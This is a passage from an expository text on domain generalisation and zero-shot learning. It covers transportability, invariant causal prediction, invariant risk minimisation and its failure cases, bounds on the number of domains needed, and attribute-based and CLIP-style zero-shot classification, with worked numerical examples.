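To decide whether a representation is transportable, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim first work out what its value reveals about each feature. Their main example has four features and combines them into three numbers:

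R1 = X1·X2·X3/X4, R2 = X1·X2/(X3·X4), R3 = X2·X3/(X1·X4).

Every feature appears in every number, but R1/R3 is the square of X1 and R1/R2 is the square of X3, so the representation determines X1 and X3 exactly. It determines only the ratio of the other two features, X2/X4, whose square is R2·R3. The method adds this ratio to the selection diagram as a new variable and applies an existing transportability algorithm to the prediction of Y from X1, X3 and the ratio.

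In this example the distribution of Y given all four features differs between domains, so covariate shift does not hold, but the representation is still transportable. One source supplies the joint behaviour of Y and X2, and the other supplies the behaviour of X4, much as the two hospitals did above.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested the resulting predictor on randomly generated models with this diagram. ERM on the pooled sources did only slightly better than random guessing, and more data did not help. A predictor that used only X1, the one feature that causes the label, did better. The predictor built from the transport formula did clearly better than both as the source samples grew, though it had the advantage of being built from the true diagram.

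### Why non-causal features can be worth keeping

The result for X1 goes against a common recommendation to use only the causes of the label, on the grounds that other correlations are unstable. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a sharper example, with two sources and a target. The label Y depends on ten yes-or-no causes. It is 1 if an odd number of them are present, except that random noise reverses it 20% of the time. Two further features are not causes of Y:

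- W records whether the noise reversed the label. It is nearly always right in the sources, but in the target it is right only half the time.
- Z is a copy of Y 90% of the time and a copy of W otherwise. Its mechanism is the same everywhere.

They measured how often three simple predictors were wrong.

| Features used | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
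| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Predicting Y from its causes alone gives an error of at least 20%, because the causes contain no information about the noise. An effect of Y does, because the noise has already affected Y. Predicting that Y equals Z can go wrong only when Z copies W, which happens 10% of the time in every domain, so the error cannot exceed 10%, however unreliable W becomes.

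Neither W nor Z causes the label, so we cannot decide which to keep and which to avoid by asking whether a feature is causal. The choice depends on whether the feature's mechanism can change, which we cannot infer from a low source error. The predictor that uses W has the lowest error in both sources, so ERM would select it.

The selection diagram shows this with an arrow from S to W and no arrow from S to Z. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing it takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because the analyst has to know how the populations differ as well as how each one works. When nobody has that knowledge, researchers often look for relationships that stay the same across several sources.

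## What domain generalisation assumes when no diagram is given

Without a selection diagram, a learner has only the data and a record of which source each example came from. Researchers link these sources to an unseen target in two ways.

Some researchers assume that the source and target domains are independent draws from one population of domains, much as the people in a survey are drawn from a population of people. Blanchard and colleagues formulated domain generalisation this way in 2011, and Muandet and colleagues took the same approach in 2013. A guarantee based on this assumption holds for most targets in the population but could fail for any particular one.

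Others assume that a relation between features and label that holds in every source also holds in the target. The target can then differ from every source in other ways, but the guarantee fails if the relation changes only in the target.

### Testing sets of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the reasoning of the lung-scan example to search for causes. If the sources share the mechanism of Y and no hidden factor interferes, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in each of them, so a set of features that fails this check cannot be the full set of causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

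1. For each subset of the features, test the hypothesis that Y has the same distribution given those features in every source.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the features that all of these subsets have in common.

Suppose that smoking affects a lung disease, which affects the result of a breathing test. In both hospitals, A and B, 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the disease, but 40% of patients smoke at A and 20% at B. The device at A gives an abnormal result for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. The corresponding figures for the older device at B are 60% and 30%.

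| Features | Group compared | Disease rate at A | Disease rate at B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all patients | 15% | 10% | no |
| Smoking | smokers | 30% | 30% | yes |
| Test | patients with an abnormal result | 41% | 18% | no |
| Smoking and test | smokers with an abnormal result | 63% | 46% | no |

Only smoking passes, so the method returns smoking. If both hospitals used the newer device, smoking and the test together would pass as well. The method would still return only smoking, because only smoking is in both subsets. It is designed to find causes, and it can discard an effect of the label that would have reliably improved prediction.

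If the hospitals also had the same share of smokers, their data would follow the same distribution. Every subset, including the empty one, would pass, so the method would return nothing. With unlimited data, adding sources can only enlarge the set it returns.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the method returns only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, the features common to all passing sets must belong to it. The guarantee therefore depends on a single test, even though the method tests every subset, which takes more than a million tests for 20 features. It doesn't ensure that the method finds any causes, since a method that always returned nothing would also satisfy it.

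One test that Peters and colleagues propose for numerical data fits a single linear regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every source. They illustrate it with yeast cells, some normal and some with a gene disabled. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more among the altered cells, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. Once the activity of another gene, YPL273W, was accounted for, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W passes as a possible cause.

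The analyst does not need to know how the sources differ, but Y must not influence which source an example belongs to. Splitting one hospital's patients by length of stay would break this rule. The disease prolongs stays, so it would be more common among smokers who stayed longer, and smoking would fail the test even though it is the only cause of the disease.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes little sense for images, where no single pixel determines whether an animal is a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) learn a representation instead. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture in the background of 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% from the other. A learner that keeps the two collections apart can detect that the link between cows and grass varies. Shuffling the collections together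 destroys that information.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation Φ and a predictor w on top of it such that w is the best choice in every source at once. Among the pairs that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest total risk:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) for every source e.

This is hard to compute because each condition is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ output the prediction itself, fix w at 1, and minimise

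Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ · [dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }.

The derivative measures how the risk in source e would change if the learner scaled all its predictions slightly up or down. If it is zero in every source, such a rescaling would not lower the risk in any of them. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary ERM.

Their main example has three numerical variables:

- X1 := noise with variance σ²
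- Y := X1 + noise with variance σ²
- X2 := Y + noise with variance 1

σ² is 10 in the first source and 20 in the second. The best linear predictor from both features is 0.09·X1 + 0.91·X2 in the first source and 0.05·X1 + 0.95·X2 in the second. The best linear predictor from X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 in both.

The penalty finds this invariant predictor. For a predictor a·X1 + b·X2 and squared error, the derivative in each source is −2 times

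σ² · [(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] − b².

This can be zero for two different values of σ² only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The only predictors without a penalty are therefore X1 and the constant 0, and X1 has the lower risk.

Requiring invariance greatly increases the error on the sources here. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two sources would choose about 0.06·X1 + 0.94·X2, with an average squared error of 0.94, compared with 15 for X1. But X1 can be the better predictor if the mechanism of X2 changes. In a target where σ² is 15 and X2 is −Y plus noise, the errors are 110 for ERM and 15 for X1. Arjovsky and colleagues allow for any change to the mechanisms of X1 and X2, and X1 is the only predictor whose error stays bounded under all of them. If X2 keeps its mechanism, however, predicting that Y equals X2 has an error of 1, however large σ² is. Invariant risk minimisation excludes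 this predictor because the best coefficient for X2 alone is 0.952 in one source and 0.976 in the other.

Invariant causal prediction would select no variables in this example, because the noise in Y differs between the sources and even X1 fails a test that compares whole distributions. Invariant risk minimisation with squared error compares only averages.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the sources extends to all targets when the relations are linear and the sources differ enough. For d inputs and a representation of rank r (the number of independent combinations of inputs it retains), the proof needs about d − r + d/r sources. With ten inputs, that is 19 sources for r = 1 and 7 for r = 5. They report that two sources were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for the non-linear representations that neural networks learn.

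*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that the method can fail when there are too few sources. In the paper's linear setting, there must be more sources than dimensions along which the domains vary. Otherwise, a predictor that relies on unstable features can do better on the objective than one that avoids them.

A small invented case shows how. Let Y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let there be three features, each with independent noise of variance 1:

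- C := Y + noise, in every domain
- A := a·Y + noise, where a varies between domains
- B := b·Y + noise, where b varies between domains

Suppose a = 3 and b = 1 in one source, and a = 1 and b = 3 in the other. Both A and B are unstable, but their sum is 4Y plus the same amount of noise in both sources, so it looks invariant. Guessing Y from the sign of A + B is wrong 0.2% of the time, compared with 16% for C, so a learner seeking the best invariant predictor will use the sum. In a target where a and b are both −2, the same guess is wrong 99.8% of the time. A third source with a = 2 and b = 3 would have shown that the invariance was a coincidence, because the sum there is 5Y plus noise.

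Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report that, for non-linear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that nearly satisfies the constraint and does well in the sources but is certain to do badly in the target. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where even an exact solution has a higher worst-case target risk than a predictor that violates the constraint.

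### When invariance across the sources is enough

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose two assumptions about the unknown selection diagram that would make it safe to rely on invariance.

The first assumption is causal mechanistic stability, which means that the sources and the target have the same causal diagram, and that any mechanism shared by all the sources also holds in the target. They give the example of photographs of cats and dogs in a room, taken in spring and summer, with autumn as the target. If the rule for switching on the light was the same in spring and summer, they assume it is the same in autumn, even though the light is on more often because there is less sunshine. If the rule differed because people used the light less in summer to save energy, it could be anything in autumn.

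With only one source, there is nothing to compare it with, so every mechanism counts as stable and the assumption implies that the target is identical to the source. Each additional source may show that another mechanism varies, so fewer mechanisms are assumed to be the same in the target.

The other assumption, r-faithfulness, rules out coincidences like A + B. If the average of Y given a representation is the same in two sources, then what the representation reveals about the features must d-separate Y, in the diagram, from the node that marks the differences between those sources.

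Under these two assumptions, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that a representation is transportable if and only if the average of Y given its value is the same in all the sources. The proof has two halves:

- *A transportable representation must be invariant.* Causal mechanistic stability allows the target to be identical to any one of the sources. If two sources gave different averages, the target could have either, so the sources would not determine the answer.
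- *An invariant representation must be transportable.* Suppose the sources agree but the target differs from them. The selection diagram then has an open path to Y from a variable whose mechanism differs in the target. By causal mechanistic stability, that mechanism must also differ between some two sources, so the same path is open between them. By r-faithfulness, those two sources could not have agreed.

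Under these assumptions, a representation will therefore transfer if and only if it passes the invariance test. Analysts can run this test without target data or a diagram, but they need enough source data to detect small differences.

A diagram can still justify predictions that causal mechanistic stability cannot. The previous section's formula for the clinic used smoking and the test together, which would fail the invariance test because the city and mining hospitals' own predictions differ. The formula worked because the analyst knew which mechanism the clinic shared with which hospital. Causal mechanistic stability cannot express that knowledge, or the knowledge that the target differs from every source. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of predicting for India from economic data on the United States and China. India's economy is surely not identical to either, but the assumption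 still allows it to be identical to one of them.

The more serious weakness is that no source data can confirm causal mechanistic stability. Suppose three hospitals have different shares of smokers but all use the newer device and record an abnormal result as 1. Smoking and the test result together pass the check for stability across the hospitals, and a smoker with a recorded 1 has a 63% probability of disease. The target is a clinic whose software records a *normal* result as 1, so a smoker with a recorded 1 there has a 10% probability of disease. The hospitals' data would be the same whichever code the clinic used, so even unlimited data from them could not reveal the problem, and someone would have to ask the clinic how it records results.

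The theorem also helps to assess methods that look for other kinds of stability. Krueger and colleagues' risk extrapolation method favours predictors with equal risk in all the sources. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give a counterexample in which Y is 1 in 90% of cases with X = 1 and 60% of cases with X = 0, in both sources. Always guessing 1 is the best rule everywhere. But if X is 1 in 90% of cases in one source and 10% in the other, this rule is wrong 13% of the time in the first and 37% in the second. Penalising this difference in risk would push the learner away from the best rule without making its predictions any safer.

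Invariant risk minimisation comes closer, but its condition is still too weak when the loss is the error rate. If the probability of disease given a representation is 63% in one hospital and 90% in another, the best guess is "disease" in both, so the condition holds even though the probabilities differ. Squared or logarithmic loss fixes this, as long as w can be any function. Another option is to require calibration in every source, so that in each hospital, 70% of patients with a score of 0.7 have the disease. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that any invariant representation yields such a score with no loss of information about the label.

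### How many domains a learner needs

If domains are random draws from a population, an unseen change is less of a threat, because changes that the sources are likely to miss are also rare among targets. Suppose 1% of clinics use the reversed code. A learner with data from 20 randomly chosen clinics has an 82% chance of never having seen that code. It may then fail badly in a clinic that uses it, but there is only a 1% chance that the next clinic does.

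In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) work out how many sources this approach requires. The learner aims for an error rate of at most τ in all but a fraction γ of new domains. They assume that some predictor in the family being considered has an error rate of at most about τ − α in every domain, where α is a safety margin, but they assume nothing about how the domains resemble each other.

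The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. A family of predictors shatters a set of domains if, for every subset of those domains, some predictor has an error below τ − α in every domain in the subset and above τ in all the others. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. To shatter two hospitals, for example, the family must contain a predictor that works in both, one that works in neither, one that works only in the first, and one that works only in the second. If the predictors that work in one hospital are always the ones that work in the other, the family cannot shatter the pair, and seeing one hospital is informative about the other.

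For a family of dimension D and n randomly drawn sources, the fraction of new domains where the learner misses its goal is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order

[D·(ln n)² + ln(1/δ)] / n.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better in general. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner needs about 20·D source domains to miss the goal in at most 5% of new domains. D is at most of order h·ln(1/α), where h is the ordinary VC dimension, so any family learnable from examples in a single domain is also learnable from a finite number of domains.

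The learner must choose the predictor whose worst error across the source domains is lowest, because ERM on the pooled data can select one that does poorly in some domains. Suppose one predictor is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while another is always right in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 25%, although its worst error is 50% and the first predictor's is 30%.

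In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) let the predictor output a set of possible labels, such as two diagnoses instead of one. The predictor succeeds in a domain if, for each label, its set includes that label in a large enough share of the cases where the label is correct. A predictor that included every label would always succeed but would be useless, so they also aim for small sets.

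Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that the success rate in the sources reliably indicates the success rate in new domains only if a version of the VC dimension, with domains in place of examples, is finite. For linear predictors with two or more features, this dimension is infinite unless something restricts the domains. This is consistent with the bound of h·ln(1/α), because they leave no margin between success and failure, and that bound grows without limit as α approaches zero. They obtain a finite number of domains by assuming that the features follow a Gaussian distribution for each label, with a spread that has the same shape in every domain. For k labels and d features, a linear predictor that succeeds in every source then fails in at most a fraction ε of new domains, given about k²·d/ε² sources, apart from constants and logarithms.

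Two papers from 2026 do not assume that the domains are sampled at random. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) lets an adversary choose all of them. The motivating case is a diagnostic tool that well-funded hospitals develop and remote clinics then use. If all the hospitals are identical and the clinic is very different, no learner can guarantee a low error at the clinic. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore set a relative goal. They consider every predictor in the family with an error of at most β in each source, and require the learner to do almost as well in the target as the one that does worst there. This guarantee is useful only when the sources are informative enough that all of these predictors do well in the target.

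Reaching this goal with K sources takes about K·h·β/(β − α)² labelled examples in total, where α is now the error that some predictor in the family achieves in every source. If the comparison also includes predictors that fail in a small fraction γ of the sources, 1/γ replaces K. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and a thousand sources, the total falls from about 40,000·h to 4,000·h for γ = 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The looser goal needs fewer examples because the learner can sample some of the sources and ignore the rest. Labelled examples from the target do not reduce the worst-case requirement until there are enough to learn from the target alone.

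Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, study sequences of domains in which each contains the one before, such as additions of numbers with up to five digits, then up to six, and so on. At each level the learner sees every correct label so far and must work out the rule for all remaining inputs. If the list of candidate rules is finite, any sequence of domains has a level by which the learner can identify the true rule, whichever it is. If the list is infinite, no single level is enough for all the rules.

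If the list has more than two rules and there are infinitely many inputs, no fixed number of levels is enough for every possible sequence. With three rules and yes-or-no labels, at least two rules must agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A sequence that starts with those inputs can delay the evidence that separates the pair for any number of levels. A guarantee for longer sums after training on short ones therefore applies only when the inputs are divided by length.

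### What robust agents must have learned

The results so far start from assumptions about the domains and derive what a learner can achieve. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start instead from the agent's performance. They prove that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture or training.

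An agent's choices reveal the probabilities behind them. Suppose an agent should treat a group of patients whenever at least half of them have a disease. An experimenter gives the disease to a random fraction q of the group and leaves the others alone. If an agent that always chooses correctly starts to treat at q = 0.286, the disease rate among the others must be 30%, because 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.30 = 0.5. By applying similar shifts to other variables, the experimenter can work out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

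The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the outcome, as when it only makes a prediction. The best decision must also depend on the domain. The shifts must include changes to individual mechanisms and mixtures of them. The agent must adapt its decisions to each shift and come at least close to the best possible result. If it only comes close, an observer can recover only an approximate model.

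A predictor can have a steady error rate and still be far from the best, like the one in the previous section that used only the ten causes. The theorem therefore does not imply that such a predictor contains a causal model. It also does not imply that source data alone can produce a robust agent, because an agent that adapts to each shift needs some information about the shift, and domain generalisation provides none.

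*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that pursue many goals, and concludes that some abilities require more causal knowledge than others. For instance, an agent that only needs the best immediate result can be optimal without learning how its actions change its surroundings.

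## What zero-shot learning assumes about unseen classes

In every case so far, the target's labels also occurred in the sources. A clinic might have different patients or a different scanner, but the source hospitals had examples of people with and without the disease. In zero-shot learning, in its original sense, the learner gets descriptions of the new classes but no examples of them.

Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio tested the idea on character recognition and on a ranking problem in drug discovery in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (2008). Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues used the name "zero-shot learning" in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009) and gave what they believed was the first formal guarantee. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling applied the approach to photographs in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009). They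 pointed out that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object, very few of which have labelled image collections. Their dataset, Animals with Attributes, has over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table of how strongly people associate each animal with each of 85 attributes.

### Predicting a class from its attributes

An attribute is a property that several classes can share, such as stripes or hooves. A class's signature is the list of its attributes. Attribute-based prediction has two stages:

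1. Train a detector for each attribute on photographs of the seen classes, which are the ones with training examples. Each detector outputs the probability that its attribute is present.
2. Compare the outputs for a new photograph with the signatures of the unseen classes, and choose the class that matches best.

Adding another class takes only a new signature, with no further training.

Suppose the seen classes include tigers and horses, and the unseen classes are zebras (stripes, hooves) and donkeys (no stripes, hooves). For a photograph of a zebra, the stripe detector outputs 0.9 and the hoof detector 0.8. The score of each class is the product of the probabilities that its signature calls for:

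- Zebra: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Donkey: (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08

Suppose tigers were the only striped animals in the training data, and the stripe detector learned to respond to orange fur. It outputs 0.2 for the zebra. The scores become 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for zebra and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for donkey, so the model wrongly predicts donkey even though both signatures are accurate.

Direct attribute prediction, the method that Lampert and colleagues' work made standard, also allows for how common each attribute is. As Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, set it out, the method chooses the class c with the highest value of

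Π_m p(a_m^c | x) / p(a_m^c).

Here x is the image, a_m^c is the value of attribute m in the signature of class c, and p(a_m^c) is the share of training classes with that value. If half the training classes have stripes, donkey still ranks first after the division. If only a tenth do, an output of 0.2 is twice the base rate, which is evidence for stripes. Leaving out hooves, which affect both classes equally, the scores are 0.2/0.1 = 2 for zebra and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for donkey. The correction can compensate for a weak detector, but it would not help if the output for the zebra fell below 0.1.

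### What must be shared, and what the description supplies

A simple causal diagram for this problem is class → attributes → image. An animal's species determines its attributes, and these determine the photograph, along with noise such as pose and lighting. If the species affects the photograph only through the listed attributes, the target prediction splits into three parts:

P*(c | x) ∝ P*(c) · Σ_a P*(a | c) · P*(x | a).

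- P*(x | a) describes how animals with given attributes look in photographs. It has to be the same as in the training data, so this is where the method needs a shared mechanism.
- P*(a | c) gives the attributes of each class. The training data cannot supply it for a class that never occurs there, so it comes from the description.
- P*(c) is how common each class is in the target. Direct attribute prediction treats the unseen classes as equally common.

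The product formula is a special case. If each class has one definite signature, the sum reduces to P(x | a^c). By Bayes' rule this is proportional to P(a^c | x)/P(a^c), and treating the attributes as independent turns that ratio into a product over attributes. This independence assumption is doubtful. Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, give the example of "terrestrial" and "farm", which are related among animals, but the method treats them as unrelated.

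The split resembles the earlier formula for the clinic, which took the behaviour of a breathing test from one hospital and the disease rate from another. However, the hospitals supplied data, whereas a description is an assertion. An unseen class also never occurs in the source, so the overlap that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume is missing by definition. Their guarantees therefore do not apply directly, and the description has to supply the information about the class that the source lacks.

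The diagram also shows what went wrong with the orange fur. When the list contains only stripes and hooves, P(x | a) is not shared, because the striped animals in the training data are orange and zebras are not. Adding colour to the list would fix this, but overlap would then fail, because the training data contain no striped animals of any other colour. Photographs of striped animals that aren't orange might help, but more photographs of tigers would not. Romera-Paredes and Torr report that much of the research on learning attributes tries to separate attributes that occur together in the training data, since they may not occur together in the target.

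For some attributes the causal account is only an analogy. Stripes affect the photograph directly, but Lampert and colleagues also allow geographic attributes. Living in Africa is not itself visible in a picture. A detector for it would have to rely on features that accompany it among the seen animals, such as a savannah background, and those features could be missing from a photograph of the same animal in a zoo.

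### How much the theory guarantees

The guarantee of Palatucci and colleagues is for classes with signatures of p yes-or-no features, where the learner chooses the class with the nearest signature. Let τ be the number of features that the detectors can get wrong while the learner still recovers the right class with probability at least 1 − γ. It is larger for a class whose signature is far from all the others. If each detector has enough training examples to reach an error rate of τ/p with probability 1 − δ, the probability of recognising an example of a new class is

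(1 − δ)^p · B · (1 − γ),

where B is the probability of at most τ mistakes in p independent attempts that each fail with probability τ/p. For p = 100, τ = 10, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.905 × 0.583 × 0.95, or about 0.50. That would be a good result with a thousand candidate classes, where a random guess is right 0.1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are as accurate on new classes as on the training classes, which was not true for the zebra. In *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022) object that it also treats the classes as a sample from one distribution, whereas researchers usually fix the seen and unseen classes in advance. This sampling assumption is equivalent to the assumption that domains are drawn at random from a population. Mazzetto and colleagues also object that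 Palatucci and colleagues learn each attribute independently and assume that either all members of a class have an attribute or none do.

Palatucci and colleagues tested their approach on brain scans of nine people, who looked at 60 words with line drawings, such as "bear" and "truck", and thought about the objects' properties. For each pair of words, they trained a model on the scans for the other 58 and had it match the pair's two scans to the right words. With descriptions based on people's answers to 218 questions, such as whether one can hold the object, the model was right 80.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on the same scans fell to 69.7% when the descriptions were instead based on how often each word occurs near 5,000 common words.

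The 60 words came from 12 categories, with five words in each. A model tested on "bear" and "dog" had therefore trained on "cat", "cow" and "horse". The results are good evidence of transfer to new members of familiar categories, but weaker evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar category.

Romera-Paredes and Torr derive a bound that depends on how the seen and unseen signatures are related. Their method scores an image x for a class with signature s as xᵀVs, where V is a matrix with one column of weights for each attribute. The learner fits V to the seen classes, then replaces their signatures with those of the unseen classes. To analyse this, they treat each image-signature pair as a single input and ask whether the image belongs to the class. The same rule determines the answer for seen and unseen classes, so only the inputs change.

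A known result on domain adaptation then applies. Apart from sampling error, it bounds the error on unseen classes by the sum of three terms: the error on seen classes, a measure of how different the two sets of pairs are, and the lowest combined error that any one linear predictor achieves on both. Romera-Paredes and Torr work out two extreme cases:

- If the unseen classes have the same signatures as the seen ones, the difference is zero. If some linear predictor is also perfect on both sets, the result is the ordinary bound for new examples from the training distribution.
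- If every unseen signature is orthogonal to every seen one, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

No entry in a signature is negative, so two signatures are orthogonal only if they share no attribute. If no seen animal has hooves, for example, the training data provide no information about the weights for hooves. Zebras and donkeys lie between the extremes, since horses have hooves and tigers have stripes. Romera-Paredes and Torr leave open how to calculate the difference from the signatures alone in such cases. They also assume that images of seen and unseen classes come from one distribution, and accept that this may often not hold. It would not hold for zebras if nothing in the training photographs looked like a zebra.

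Mazzetto and colleagues separate errors caused by detectors that fail on the new classes from errors caused by descriptions that don't distinguish those classes from each other. Without strong assumptions, detector error can be arbitrarily large, because there are no labelled examples to limit it. They therefore assume perfect detectors and calculate how much error the descriptions alone can cause. Each description lists how often each attribute appears in examples of the class. They also assume that all classes are equally common, though the method can handle other known frequencies.

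In one of their examples, two classes have two attributes, each present in half of the members of each class. If members of the first class have both attributes or neither, and members of the second have exactly one, counting attributes always identifies the class. If members of both classes have both or neither, every rule is wrong half the time. The descriptions are the same in both cases, so in the language of transportability, they do not determine the probability of a class given the attributes.

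The lower bound of Mazzetto and colleagues, Q, is the error of the best possible rule in the worst situation that fits the descriptions. For two classes it is

Q = ½ · (1 − max_i |α_i − β_i|),

where α_i and β_i are the shares of examples with attribute i in the first and second class. Suppose stripes are visible in 95% of zebra photographs and 5% of donkey photographs, and hooves in 80% of both. Q is then ½ · (1 − 0.90), or 5%. A further attribute with shares of 90% and 10% would not lower it, because it might mislead in the same photographs as the stripes. Judging by stripes alone gives an error of exactly 5% however the attributes are correlated, so nobody can prove a higher lower bound. On real data, a method that combines attributes may still do better than Q.

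For more classes, Mazzetto and colleagues compute Q by linear programming, with at least one variable for each combination of class and attribute pattern. Ten classes and 15 attributes give 327,680 combinations, and each added attribute doubles the number, so they used at most 15. On standard image datasets, the errors of existing methods could be far above the bound, most probably because the detectors did not carry over perfectly. On synthetic data without this problem, the errors were close to the bound. A version for pairs of classes was also useful as a warning, since it was high for many pairs of animals and pairs of vehicles, which existing methods often confused.

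An analyst can calculate in advance how well a description separates the new classes, but has to assume that the detectors will work on those classes.

### When seen classes compete

The usual tests of zero-shot learning use only images of unseen classes, and the learner chooses only among those classes. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) calls this unrealistic because the seen classes are often more common. In generalised zero-shot learning, test images come from both seen and unseen classes, and the learner must choose among all of them.

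Chao and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy on Animals with Attributes (40 seen and 10 unseen classes) and on a bird dataset (150 seen and 50 unseen). The table shows results for direct attribute prediction and for the more accurate of two versions of synthesised classifiers, a method that builds each unseen class's classifier from parts learned on the seen classes.

| Dataset and method | Unseen classes, choosing among unseen | Unseen classes, choosing among all | Seen classes, choosing among seen | Seen classes, choosing among all |
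|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, direct attribute prediction | 51.1% | 2.4% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Animals, synthesised classifiers | 73.4% | 0.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Birds, direct attribute prediction | 38.8% | 4.0% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Birds, synthesised classifiers | 54.4% | 13.2% | 73.0% | 72.0% |

The zero-shot learners assigned nearly all images of unseen animals to seen classes. Chao and colleagues explain that the classifiers for seen classes had no examples of unseen classes from which to learn to reject them, so scores for seen classes tend to be higher than scores for unseen ones. If horse is a seen class and zebra is unseen, a photograph of a zebra might score 0.80 for horse and 0.72 for zebra, and so be labelled a horse.

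Their remedy, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class. With γ = 0.1, the score for horse falls to 0.70 and zebra becomes the highest-scoring class. But a photograph of a horse that scores 0.75 for horse and 0.70 for zebra would then be misclassified as a zebra. Chao and colleagues therefore compare methods by plotting accuracy on seen classes against accuracy on unseen classes for all values of γ, and measuring the area under the curve.

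They also suggest reading γ as a prior belief about how likely an image is to come from an unseen class. On this reading, the problem is an extreme form of label shift, in which the unseen classes have a frequency of zero in the source. Their frequency in the target has to come from elsewhere, as with disease prevalence, because a description of a zebra contains no information about how many zebras to expect.

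Chao and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with idealised ones built from the visual features of each class. Existing methods did much worse than this ideal, which suggests that better descriptions would help greatly. A true zero-shot learner cannot use the idealised descriptions, however, because calculating them requires images of the unseen classes.

### From descriptions to captions and prompts

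Writing down attributes for every class takes a lot of work, so researchers looked for descriptions that already existed. One option is a word vector, a list of numbers that represents the class's name and is computed from the contexts where the name appears in ordinary text. This vector can replace the signature s in a score like xᵀVs.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns both sides of the comparison from images with captions. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, describe how it classifies. One neural network converts the image into a vector z, and another converts a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra", into a vector z_c. CLIP chooses the class with the highest value of

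z_c · z / (‖z_c‖ ‖z‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The text vector therefore does the job of the weights in an ordinary classifier, without any labelled examples from the dataset in question.

The prompt "a photo of a zebra" does not describe what a zebra looks like, so using it is different from attribute-based prediction. CLIP must already have learned to connect the word with the animal's appearance, most simply from captioned photographs of zebras. If it learned from such photographs, zebras are not an unseen class in the original sense. A prompt such as "a horse-like animal with black and white stripes" would be closer to the original problem, unless CLIP had also learned what that phrase usually refers to.

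Users of language models extended the term to zero-shot prompting, in which the user states a task in words, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and gives no solved examples. Larochelle and colleagues had ended their 2008 paper with a similar idea, an agent that receives a specification of a problem before trying to solve it, with few or no examples. The task in a prompt may be new to the model, or it may appear many times in the training text.

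The term now covers problems with different requirements:

| Use of "zero-shot" | What the learner has no examples of | What tells it what to predict | What must carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sense | the class | a description of the class | how attributes appear in inputs |
| Pretrained models | the test dataset or task, in labelled form | a class name or an instruction | whatever the model learned in pretraining |
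| Causal transportability | the target domain | assumptions about which mechanisms are shared | those mechanisms |

The assumptions in the last row can include how to chain learned mechanisms, so their role is similar to a description's.

### Transfer or familiar material

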